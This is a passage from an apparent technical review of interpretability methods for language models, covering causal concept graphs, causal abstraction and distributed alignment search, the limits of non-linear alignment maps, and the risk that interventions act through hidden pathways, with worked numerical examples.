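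Even if every assumption holds, the theorem does little to rule out mixing between concepts in the story graph. A recovered concept can include any of its causes that also points to everything the concept points to. The "condition" may therefore contain some of the background, and the "ending" may contain both of the others. Only the background is identified up to scale. Chen and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. A graph with some arrows known to be missing would test the method better.

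### Causal Concept Graphs and their score

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, report what looks like a direct causal test. They used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, and prompts from three reasoning datasets, with 300 examples from each. For each prompt they averaged the layer-12 latents over all tokens and trained a sparse autoencoder with 256 features on the averages. They kept the 64 most frequently active features as concepts. If C is the table of concept activations, with one row per prompt, they looked for a sparse matrix W without loops such that

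C ≈ CW

The resulting graphs had between 226 and 260 arrows. Averaging over tokens discards the tokens' order, so the graphs cannot show the steps of the "stepwise reasoning" in the paper's title.

The paper's main result is a "Causal Fidelity Score" of 5.65, against 1.03 for random choice. The score compares the 20 concepts with the most outgoing arrows to 20 random ones. For each concept i, it sets the concept's activation to zero and measures how much the predictions CW change for the concepts i points to. Because the model is linear, removing concept i changes the prediction for concept j by exactly its activation times W_ij. The effect therefore reduces to

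Δ_i = (sum of concept i's activations) × (average W_ij over its outgoing arrows)

Anyone can calculate the printed formula from the tables C and W without running GPT-2, so it involves no intervention on the language model.

The score is the average of the ratio Δ(central) / Δ(random). To avoid dividing by zero, the formula replaces any denominator below 0.001 with 0.001, and it caps each ratio at 10. A random concept with no outgoing arrows has an effect of zero, so comparing it with almost any central concept gives a ratio of 10. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that random concepts often have no outgoing arrows and that many ratios reach the cap. Suppose central concepts had no advantage at all over random concepts with arrows, so that those ratios were exactly 1. If a share s of the random concepts had no arrows, the score would be

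10s + (1 − s)

which equals 5.65 when s is about 0.52. The data may not look like this, but the score alone cannot rule it out.

The researchers call 5.65 a lower bound because of the cap, but it is a lower bound only on the uncapped ratio, whose size depends on the arbitrary floor of 0.001. The score could well have been lower if they had drawn the random concepts only from those with outgoing arrows, as they suggest for future work.

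The random baseline of 1.03 is also puzzling. If a fifth of all concepts had no outgoing arrows, 16% of random pairings would pair a concept that has them with one that doesn't. At up to 10 points each, these pairings alone could bring the average to 1.6. The reported baseline is therefore hard to reconcile with many concepts without outgoing arrows, which suggests that the researchers calculated it in some other way. It is also identical for all three datasets, down to its standard deviation of 0.034, although the graphs differ. The researchers attribute the highest score, 5.77 on LogiQA, to that dataset's cleaner deductive structure. But their chart shows that the LogiQA prompts contained almost no words, because the dataset stores the text of its problems in a separate field.

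At most, then, the score can show that concepts with many outgoing arrows have larger effects than others *within the fitted linear model*. The other two methods, which choose concepts by the size or variance of their activations, scored 2.48 and 3.38. It is unsurprising that they did worse, since the score measures effects along the arrows of the same graph that the winning method uses to choose its concepts.

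### What an arrow within one layer can mean

All the graphs in these studies connect concepts from a single layer, where residual-stream latents can affect one another only through sampled tokens. Song and colleagues recorded activations on the Pile, a collection of existing text, so the model sampled none of the tokens. The arrows in their graph therefore cannot represent effects of one recorded latent on another, however accurate the coefficients are.

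Shared causes in earlier layers are a likelier explanation. Suppose a layer-3 latent c records that the text is a court document, and two layer-5 concepts are a = c + noise and b = c + noise, where c and both noises have a variance of 1. The best linear prediction of b from a has the coefficient

covariance(a, b) / variance(a) = 1/2

yet setting a to any value leaves b unchanged. The models above assume that the noise in different concepts is independent. Unless the fit discovers c as a concept in its own right, it has to explain the correlation with an arrow between a and b. Song and colleagues themselves observe that strongly connected concepts tend to be active on very similar prompts.

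Other arrows may reflect overlap between features. A full date contains a month, so "month → full date" could just connect a broad feature to a more specific one. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) build graphs of this broad-to-specific relation without claiming that one feature acts on the other. They warn that even these arrows can be spurious when two features often occur together or have similar directions. Their method therefore accepts an arrow only if the specific feature improves the reconstruction beyond what the broader ones provide.

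The best defence of concept graphs is that they suggest hypotheses with little effort. With 3,072 concepts and 20 delays, there are about 189 million possible delayed arrows, far too many to test one at a time. Song and colleagues examined the 100 largest coefficients, which are few enough to test experimentally. The coefficients also summarise patterns over millions of tokens, so they could help researchers choose prompts to trace with an attribution graph. The linear model is a reasonable start, since richer models don't yet scale to this many concepts. But Song and colleagues did not rerun Pythia to test any of these arrows.

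Such a test is straightforward for "appeals → affirmed". The target has to be in a later layer:

1. Run the model on new court documents and record the "appeals" concept in the original layer, a matching "affirmed" feature in later layers, and the logit of "AFFIRMED" at the position just before it.
2. Run the same documents again, subtracting the "appeals" concept's contribution from the latent where it is active, and let everything after it recompute.
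3. Compare the changes with those from removing other concepts that are equally active but have no arrow to "affirmed".
4. Change the earlier-layer latents that detect court documents, and check whether "appeals" and "affirmed" both respond.

If removing "appeals" weakens "affirmed" in later layers much more than the controls do, the arrow points to a real link, though one between different layers. If only step 4 has a clear effect, a shared cause is the better explanation. That result would not be conclusive, because court documents contain many legal words and the model may have other ways to anticipate the verdict.

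The test must change for arrows within one token, such as "month → full date". Subtracting the month concept may immediately lower the measured value of the date concept, before any later layer has run. This only means that the two directions overlap, so the encoder picks up part of one when it measures the other. The experimenter should instead change the latents of earlier layers and check whether some of them change the month concept without changing the date concept.

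## Testing whether the model follows a proposed algorithm

With attribution graphs and concept graphs, researchers start from the network and then have to work out what the arrows compute. They can also start with an algorithm that the model might follow, then check whether the network responds to interventions as the algorithm would.

Suppose a model correctly adds three numbers, a, b and c. It might add the first two and then the third:

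S = a + b

output = S + c

The model might instead compute T = b + c first and then add a. Both algorithms give the same answer on every input, so checking the model's answers can't show which one it uses. They differ only in the intermediate values they store, so a test has to change those values.

### What it means for a network to follow an algorithm

Causal abstraction makes this idea precise. In the definition that Geiger and colleagues use, each variable X of the algorithm has a set of latents that doesn't overlap with any other variable's, and a function π_X that maps the values of those latents to a value of X. Every value of X must correspond to at least one state of its latents, but some latents may not represent anything in the algorithm. Together, these functions form a map τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm.

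They also translate interventions. If an intervention i sets the latents for S to values that π_S translates as 9, the matching intervention on the algorithm, ω(i), sets S to 9. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

τ(the network's run under i) = the algorithm's run under ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a translation, and also when nobody intervenes. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

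Many familiar experiments are special cases of testing whether a model follows a proposed algorithm. For example, *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats ordinary activation patching as a test of a very simple algorithm, a chain from the input through one intermediate variable to the output.

### Swapping one sum for another

Nobody can try every intervention on a real network. Researchers mostly use interchange interventions, which give a variable the value it has on a second input. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6). Without any intervention, the right answers are 6 and 15. The test then goes as follows:

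1. Run the algorithm on the source and note that S = 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run the algorithm on the base with S set to 9. It gives 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the source and save the latents that supposedly hold S.
4. Run the network on the base with those latents set to their saved values, and check whether it outputs 12.

An output of 12 agrees with the proposed algorithm, but the experimenter would also get 12 if the swap had actually replaced T instead of S, because T is 5 + 6 = 11 on the source and 1 + 11 = 12. The totals match because each number in the source is 3 larger than in the base, so replacing any two of them adds 6. A source of (4, 5, 9) would distinguish the two swaps, because swapping S should still give 12 while swapping T should give 1 + 14 = 15.

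Researchers therefore repeat the test on many varied pairs and calculate

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps after which the network gives the predicted output / all swaps

If the network gives the predicted output after 170 of 200 swaps, the accuracy is 0.85. How strongly this suggests that the network follows the algorithm depends on what a network could score without following it. Suppose a variable has two equally common values and the researcher picks sources at random. Half of the swaps leave the variable unchanged, so a network that solves the task but doesn't respond to the swaps scores at least 0.5.

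### Learning where the network stores a variable

The test requires knowing which latents hold S, and S may not have a neuron of its own. Suppose a network stores two numbers,

u = (S + c)/√2, v = (S − c)/√2

and outputs √2 · u. On the base input, u is about 4.24 and v is 0. On the source they are about 10.61 and 2.12. Swapping u gives 15, the source's answer, and swapping v leaves the base's answer at 6. Neither swap gives 12, although the network does contain S.

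S is the latent's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. It equals 3 on the base input and 9 on the source input. Replacing only this component, changing it from 3 to 9, raises both u and v by 4.24. The new u is 8.49, and the network outputs 12.

Distributed alignment search finds such directions by training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the method, which works like this for one variable:

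1. Choose a layer, a text position and a number of dimensions, k.
2. Multiply the base and source latents by a matrix R that turns the axes without changing lengths or angles.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the turned base latent with those of the turned source latent, and turn the result back.
4. Run the rest of the network and compare its output with the algorithm's prediction, y*.

In symbols, with d as the size of the latent,

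h_new = Rᵀ [coordinates 1 to k of R h_source, coordinates k+1 to d of R h_base]

loss = −average of log p(y* | base input, swap)

Gradient descent adjusts R to lower the loss, and the model's own weights stay fixed. With k = 1, the swap only involves one learned direction r of length 1:

h_new = h_base + (r · h_source − r · h_base) r

The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs kept out of training, because a matrix that can rotate thousands of axes may fit accidental patterns in the training pairs. The loss depends only on the network's final output, so training never directly checks that the swapped part translates into the right value of S on ordinary inputs. The argument that the network follows the algorithm therefore rests entirely on how swaps change the output.

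The subspace may miss part of the variable if k is too small, and it includes other variables if k is too large. In the two-number example, swapping both dimensions replaces c as well as S and gives 15.

Researchers can try several sizes or let training choose one. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, use a version called Boundless DAS, which gives coordinate i a swap weight of

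σ((i − lower)/β) · σ((upper − i)/β)

where σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1 and training adjusts the two boundaries. With boundaries at 0 and 10 and β = 1, coordinate 12 has a weight of about 0.12, so the swap replaces 12% of it. As training lowers β towards zero, this weight vanishes, and each coordinate ends up either fully inside or fully outside the subspace.

### A direction that works in several languages

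Some of this method's clearest successes involve grammar. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use the same internal variable for the same grammatical rule in different languages. For verb agreement, the variable records whether the subject is singular or plural. The researchers learned one direction in the model's representations from English pairs such as "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are", then swapped values along that direction in Italian sentences.

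They did this for verb agreement, pronoun gender and a type of embedded question, using 15 languages and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. Not every language has all three constructions. Chinese, for example, has no grammatical number. The researchers trained each direction for only 100 steps, with four pairs per step. They used 100 held-out pairs to measure the odds, which show how much a swap favours the source's word over the base's word.

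Directions learned in one language worked in others, with significantly larger effects than in the controls. One control measured whether the swap also shifted the model between unrelated words such as "dog" and "run". Another applied a direction learned for one construction to a different construction. The directions also worked when the researchers tested other grammatical words after the same contexts, so they weren't tied to particular words such as "is" and "are".

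Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar at all nine sentence positions tested, and the directions also transferred between scripts. Both results would be unlikely if the directions only fitted accidental features of the English examples.

The odds measure a shift in the model's preference, which is a weaker standard than requiring exactly the predicted answer. The experiment also locates only one variable and, as Boguraev and colleagues point out, doesn't reveal the complete mechanism. Finding a direction that controls singular and plural doesn't show how the model identifies the subject.

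### Several algorithms for one pronoun

Results are harder to interpret when several algorithms are plausible. Trinley and colleagues studied short texts about two people. In one, the first sentence calls a technician "they", the second calls a customer "she", and the third returns to the technician but leaves the pronoun blank. A model could fill the blank by reusing the technician's pronoun ("they"), repeating the latest pronoun ("she") or following a stereotype about technicians ("he").

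The researchers ran Boundless DAS for each of these algorithms on six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. At the best layer, accuracy ranged from 0.60 to 1.00, compared with about 0.33 for guessing among the three pronouns. These scores are somewhat inflated because they chose the best layer by its score on the evaluation data. In Gemma-2-9B, the algorithm that reuses the right pronoun and the one that repeats the latest pronoun both scored 1.00, and the stereotype algorithm scored 0.90. The three give different answers for the technician, but they predict the same pronoun on many other swaps, so all of them can score well.

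Trinley and colleagues then built datasets meant to isolate each algorithm. Scores now ranged from 0.25 to 1.00, but the algorithms were still hard to separate. On the dataset for reusing the right pronoun, all three scored at least 0.93 in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers also tested the subspace learned for each algorithm on the other datasets. The subspace for repeating the latest pronoun behaved differently from the other two, which tended to score high or low together and probably overlap.

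The study's main result is that a mixture of the three mechanisms explains 91% to 99.5% of the models' behaviour. The researchers swapped whole latents, without any learned subspace, and fitted a formula with adjustable weights for the three mechanisms to the resulting pronoun probabilities. The percentage measures how similar the formula's probabilities are to the models', on a lenient scale, and is not an interchange intervention accuracy. With only the term for reusing the right pronoun, the formula still scored between 70% and 98%. The study gives good evidence that several influences compete to determine the pronoun, but weaker evidence that each has a separate location in the network.

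### A carry that swaps could not control

Arithmetic seems ideal for this test because the algorithm taught at school is well known. In each column, the algorithm adds the two digits and the incoming carry, writes down the last digit of the sum, and carries a 1 if the sum is 10 or more. In 1234 + 2143 = 3377, nothing carries into the tens column. If a swap changes that carry from 0 to 1, a model that follows the algorithm should output 3387, with only the tens digit changed.

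In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tried this swap on the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after it had learned from example answers and again in its final version, after reinforcement learning. At the end of the prompt, probes identified the incoming carry correctly 71% of the time on average in the first version and 74% in the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value.

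Dalton trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs of four-digit problems and used 256 others to choose the best version. On 64 held-out pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) in the earlier model and eight (12.5%) in the final one. Accuracy on the 256 pairs was similarly low, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so an unlucky test set isn't the explanation. The subspace took up about half of the latent's 4,096 dimensions, so it wasn't too small to have an effect. In a separate test, Dalton replaced whole latents at eight neighbouring positions, which never produced the complete predicted answer.

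The final model usually adds correctly (in one comparison, 93% of its answers were right when it wrote out its reasoning and finished), so it must have some method that works. It might spread the carry over several positions or layers, or store it in a form that no rotation can isolate. Later layers might also recompute the carry, because a swap at one position leaves the original digits available at others. Or the search might have missed a subspace that exists, or the model might not use carries the way the school algorithm does. Dalton's results can't distinguish between these explanations. They count against the claim that a linear subspace at the tested places controls the carry, but they don't show that the model never computes a carry.

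### Why an unrestricted map can match any algorithm

If a rotation can't isolate the carry, a more flexible function might. The function that assigns parts of a latent to the algorithm's variables is called an alignment map. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps, provided that they are reversible. Sutter and colleagues proved that without further limits, such maps make the test empty. *Any* algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of *any* network, for all interventions that use values obtainable from actual inputs. Their proof makes five assumptions:

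- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text, because one can list all finite strings.
- Different inputs produce different latents at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.
- At every layer, each possible output has some latent that would produce it. A known limitation of the last layer can break this in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.
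- The algorithm fits into the network. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer. Large networks have plenty of room for most algorithms.
- The network solves the task whenever nobody intervenes.

The addition example shows roughly how the proof works. Suppose a network really computes b + c first, and we want to show that it computes S = a + b. Because every input has its own latent, a map can send the latent for (1, 2, 3) to the pair

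(3, code for 1-2-3)

and the latent for (4, 5, 6) to

(9, code for 4-5-6)

Swapping the first entry gives (9, code for 1-2-3). No actual input produces this pair, so we can define the map to turn it back into a latent that makes the network output 12. We assume such a latent exists. Repeating this for every combination gives perfect accuracy even though the network never added a and b, because the map itself contains the answers.

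The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps made of small reversible neural networks. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task of naming the person who receives something. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person introduced.

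The maps reached 100% accuracy on models of every size when the weights were random. Such models can't do the task, so the maps must have learned what the models had not. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The smallest trained models also fail at the task, and the maps still aligned them with the algorithm, though less accurately than the random models.

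The researchers also examined the largest model throughout training. It began to learn the task around step 3,000, but the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. The accuracy of a rotation rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy but sometimes exceeded it, which suggests that even a rotation can contribute part of the answer.

Flexible maps can also obscure where a network represents its variables. In a second experiment, small networks were given the same task as the toy circuit with three gates, which was to determine whether two pairs of objects both matched or both differed. Rotations were less accurate in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the intermediate results are harder to separate there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so this difference disappeared.

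### How to keep the test meaningful

The most direct solution is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues think restricting the maps to linear ones may be advisable when researchers have reason to believe that the model stores the variable linearly. But nobody knows this in advance, and a test that allows only linear maps can't find a variable stored in another way. Geiger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do so. The absence of examples is weak evidence that large language models store causal variables only linearly, because nearly all the searches have used linear maps.

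One could instead allow more complex maps and report their complexity along with the accuracy. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, because a powerful probe can learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. They proposed several ways to penalise complexity but did not agree on how much to allow.

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the map between them is complicated, because the map lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour. Researchers usually want to predict what a model will do on inputs they haven't tried, and a map that works only on the inputs used to build it doesn't help them do that.

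They give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces. If the child does this by comparing the pairs, that method should also work when arrows replace the faces. They also cite research in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's answers to altered questions, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

Sutter and colleagues' results support this requirement. The random models scored 100% on held-out sentences with familiar names, but the map for the name task failed when the training and test sentences used different names. Keeping some pairs out of training is therefore not enough. The test inputs must also differ from the training inputs in a way the algorithm ignores.

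Geiger and colleagues also say that maps like those in the theorem are hard to learn in practice. That is true for one algorithm, which copies one of the four objects and then computes the answer. Its score stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps, apparently because the maps weren't powerful enough. But the name task shows that other misleading maps are easy to learn.

Criteria for what counts as a representation can also justify limits on the map. Geiger and colleagues discuss three. A latent represents the sum of a and b if it carries information about the sum, if the network uses that information for the task, and if the latent can misrepresent it. Suppose a network that adds three numbers is given 7, 8 and 2, stores 14 where it should store 15, and outputs 16. We can explain the mistake by saying that the latent misrepresents the sum of 7 and 8. A modified algorithm in which 7 plus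 8 makes 14 would fit the network better, but it would treat the mistake as part of the algorithm.

These criteria are sensible, but they don't yet exclude the maps in the theorem. Whether a latent carries and uses information about the sum depends on its causal role, and an unrestricted map can give it whatever role the algorithm requires. A theory of representation could rule out such maps only if it had some independent way to determine what a latent represents. Geiger and colleagues treat this as an option and base their own account of explanation on generalisation.

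The demand for generalisation seems the most useful of these replies in practice, because researchers can test for it without first settling how models store information. It also helps to run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the random copy scores as high as the trained model, the score is not evidence of anything that training has produced.

### Many perfect explanations of one small network

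Even with simple maps, more than one algorithm can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can calculate XOR as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These two algorithms always give the same output but use different intermediate variables.

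The network was small enough for a nearly exhaustive search. The researchers tested two algorithms by assigning each algorithm's variables to groups of neurons in every possible way. They found 159 assignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. All 159 used simple maps that only specified which activations of some neurons count as 0 and which as 1.

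Starting from circuits gave even more interpretations. The researchers deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that matched the activations of each circuit's neurons. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, or more than 45,000 in total. This test for circuits is generous, because a circuit that computes XOR on its own may not be the part that the full network relies on.

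This is partly because XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little noise, so many different intermediate variables fit equally well. But larger networks also had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to about 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment.

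When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell with each additional gate, up to four. Language models perform far more tasks, so they may have fewer alternative explanations than these networks. Nobody has shown this, and it is impossible to search a language model exhaustively. The researchers did search the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, which is larger than the logic-gate networks, and found 3,209 working circuits.

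They note that several explanations may be acceptable if they all help predict and control the network. That is reasonable as long as the explanations agree on the cases people care about. The two ways of adding three numbers always give the same total, but they predict different errors if something disturbs the network's sum of a and b.

### What a high score supports

High accuracy on held-out pairs supports the claim that, for inputs like those tested, setting this subspace at this place changes the output as the algorithm predicts. The model itself is more likely to supply the variable if the map is simple, random networks score low, and the swap also works on new kinds of input. Even then, the swap may work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, and checking for this requires separate tests.

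To support one algorithm over another, researchers need swaps for which the two predict different outputs. A thousand pairs like (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) would give S and T the same score, but a few pairs like (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 9) could distinguish them. The score on these distinguishing swaps may therefore matter more than the average over all swaps.

The pattern of failures is also informative when accuracy is high but not perfect. If an addition model fails on 30 of 200 swaps and the failures are scattered at random, the algorithm may be a good approximation with some interference from the rest of the network. If all 30 involve values of S above 9, the model probably handles larger sums in another way, so the algorithm describes only part of what the model does.

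## Checking that an intervention worked through the model's own mechanism

An intervention can produce the predicted answer even if the model never uses the proposed mechanism on its own. Later layers process whatever state a researcher gives them, including states that no ordinary input would produce. Such a state may activate a normally inactive part of the network, which may then produce the predicted output.

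An intervention can easily create latents that a model doesn't produce on ordinary inputs. Suppose the latents it does produce fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. A researcher who combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gets (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. Each coordinate has an ordinary value, but no ordinary input produces the two together. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem for every combination.

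In tests on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three common intervention methods all produced latents that differed more from ordinary latents than one set of ordinary latents did from another. One method adds the average difference between two groups of latents, another replaces a latent with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and the third swaps a subspace found by Boundless DAS.

### When an off-distribution state matters

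Many of these differences are harmless. Suppose the next layer multiplies the latent h by a matrix W, and v is in the null space of W, meaning Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v doesn't change the layer's output, even if it creates a state that never occurs naturally. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 2 to 5 has no effect on them.

Grant and colleagues illustrate a harmful case with a small network that labels a latent "A" if any of three units fires and "B" otherwise. One of the units computes

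ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The ordinary A latents are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the ordinary B latents are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). This unit never fires on any of them, because the sum in the brackets is 0, 0, −1 or −2. The other two units detect A.

A researcher now takes the average difference between A and B, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds it to the first B latent. The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The sum is now 0.5, so the silent unit fires, while the two units that normally detect A do not. The label changes to "A" as predicted, but only because of a unit that no ordinary input activates. Grant and colleagues call such a route a hidden pathway. (Adding the same vector to the other B latent activates one of the normal detectors, so one intervention can work properly on some inputs and not on others.)

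A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a further input can push the label to "C". That input normally has to exceed 1.25 to do so, but after the intervention 0.75 is enough. An experimenter who tests only lower values will miss the change.

Their proposed remedy adds a penalty to the training of distributed alignment search:

total loss = alignment loss + ε × distance from the target

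The penalty pulls the altered latents toward the average of ordinary latents that already have the variable values the swap should produce, and ε sets its strength. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small ε brought the altered latents closer to ordinary ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In small artificial networks, a version trained on the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and worked better on classes left out of training.

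As Grant and colleagues say, this reduces both harmless and harmful deviations and doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. The target also may not be an ordinary state. In their example, the average of the two A latents is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates none of the three units, so the network would label it "B".

### The dispute over dormant subspaces

Researchers had already argued about a special case of this problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network that copies its input x by way of three numbers:

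h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third carries x to the output.

Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. Swapping h₃ changes the output to 5, as expected. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes h from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This second swap leaves h₃ unchanged. It changes the dormant h₂ based on how much the disconnected h₁ differs between the two inputs.

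Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2, using the task with Mary and John. In this task, the S-inhibition heads send the name movers the position of the repeated name. The researchers used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that carries this information, first in the residual stream after layer 8 and then in the neurons of that layer's feed-forward network. That network's 3,072 neurons write to only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity are disconnected. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

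| What the researchers swapped | Residual stream | Feed-forward neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The whole latent | 124% | −8% |
| The learned direction | 141% | 47% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 128% | 14% |

Swapping all the neurons in the layer slightly strengthened the right answer, but swapping just one direction among them removed nearly half of the model's preference for it. Most of this effect disappeared when the part of the direction disconnected from the model's output was removed. Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They therefore expect to find such directions in most feed-forward layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream. This could also explain why people can edit a fact in a model by changing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

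*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by a group that includes some of the developers of distributed alignment search, rejects the word "illusion" and treats these effects as ordinary facts about how networks represent information. It argues that in the toy network even h₃ fails the test of removing the disconnected part, because the swap then gives 1.8 instead of 5.

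That figure depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, and the swap then gives 5, so h₃ passes. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the output depends on only one direction of h. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works, so the evidence has to come from real models.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the neuron direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction. They got similar figures when they repeated the search, and they interpret 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components contribute to the answer, so a single component that halves the preference is important even if it can't reverse the answer alone.

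In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a search could succeed by overfitting. The GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss. If the neurons normally carried the position signal, swapping all of them should have had some of the expected effect. Two groups of neurons could carry the signal and cancel each other out, but the success with random weights makes this less likely. Still, requiring high interchange intervention accuracy would have ruled out the neuron direction. The dispute did not settle whether a hidden pathway could also produce high accuracy.

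### Planting pathways in real models

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by building hidden pathways into GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each test they added 24 artificial units to a layer after the point of intervention. A unit's activation is

a = ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the input to that layer's feed-forward network at the final position and u is a fixed direction. The researchers set b slightly above the highest value that u · x reaches on any test prompt. All the units therefore stay silent on all the prompts, and the model's answers don't change. Suppose u · x never exceeds 2.0 and b is 2.3. If an intervention pushes u · x to 3.3, the unit's activation is 1. The researchers scaled the output so that exceeding b by one standard deviation of u · x shifts the logit difference between the two answers by about 3.

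The constructed pathways are of four kinds. "Silent" units write directly to the residual stream, "hijack" units drive one existing neuron, and "distributed" units drive 64. These three kinds are unit-visible, meaning that at least one neuron or planted unit leaves its normal range. "In-range" pathways drive 128 neurons but keep each within its normal range, so only the combination is unusual.

One task was subject-verb agreement ("The keys near the cabinet" followed by "are" or "is"). The other was pronoun gender ("The king from Paris said that" followed by "he" or "she"). The study covered 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions, including controls without planted pathways. For each successful intervention in a model with planted pathways, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off and checked whether the answer flipped back. If it did, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.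 Researchers can't normally check this, because they don't know which hidden pathways a model contains.

### Why distance fails and clamping sometimes works

One safeguard is to reject interventions that move a latent too far from ordinary latents. Liu and Chen scored this detector and others by how often each ranked a randomly chosen intervention that succeeded through the wrong mechanism as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one that succeeded through the model's own. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

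Liu and Chen measured distance to the nearest ordinary latent and distance to a flat approximation of the 30 nearest. Both measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the gender task, and neither scored above 0.62 on either task. Scores below 0.5 mean that wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to ordinary latents than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push may be enough to set off a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the normal mechanism often takes a larger one.

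Distance also can't separate harmless changes from harmful ones. In a small artificial network, Liu and Chen set the distance thresholds to catch 90% of the harmful cases, but these thresholds also flagged 93% to 100% of harmless changes in the null space. A procedure from Grant and colleagues adds the unusual part of the altered latent to other runs and checks whether the output changes. It flagged only 4% of the harmless changes, but its scores in the language models ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

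Liu and Chen's own detector looks at what happens after the intervention:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer as the intervention, and record the normal range of every neuron in the later feed-forward layers.
2. Repeat the intervention. Go through these layers in order and clamp every neuron to its range, so that a neuron above its upper limit gets the value of that limit.
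3. Measure how much of the preference for the new answer disappears.

They divide the loss by the typical size of the logit difference on ordinary prompts:

hidden-pathway contribution = (logit difference − logit difference after clamping) / typical logit difference

If the intervention gives a logit difference of 4 in favour of the new answer, clamping lowers it to 0.5, and the typical size is 3.5, the contribution is (4 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 1. This means that neurons outside their usual range account for as much of the effect as a typical logit difference. A harmless change in the null space has a contribution of zero because it doesn't affect the later neurons.

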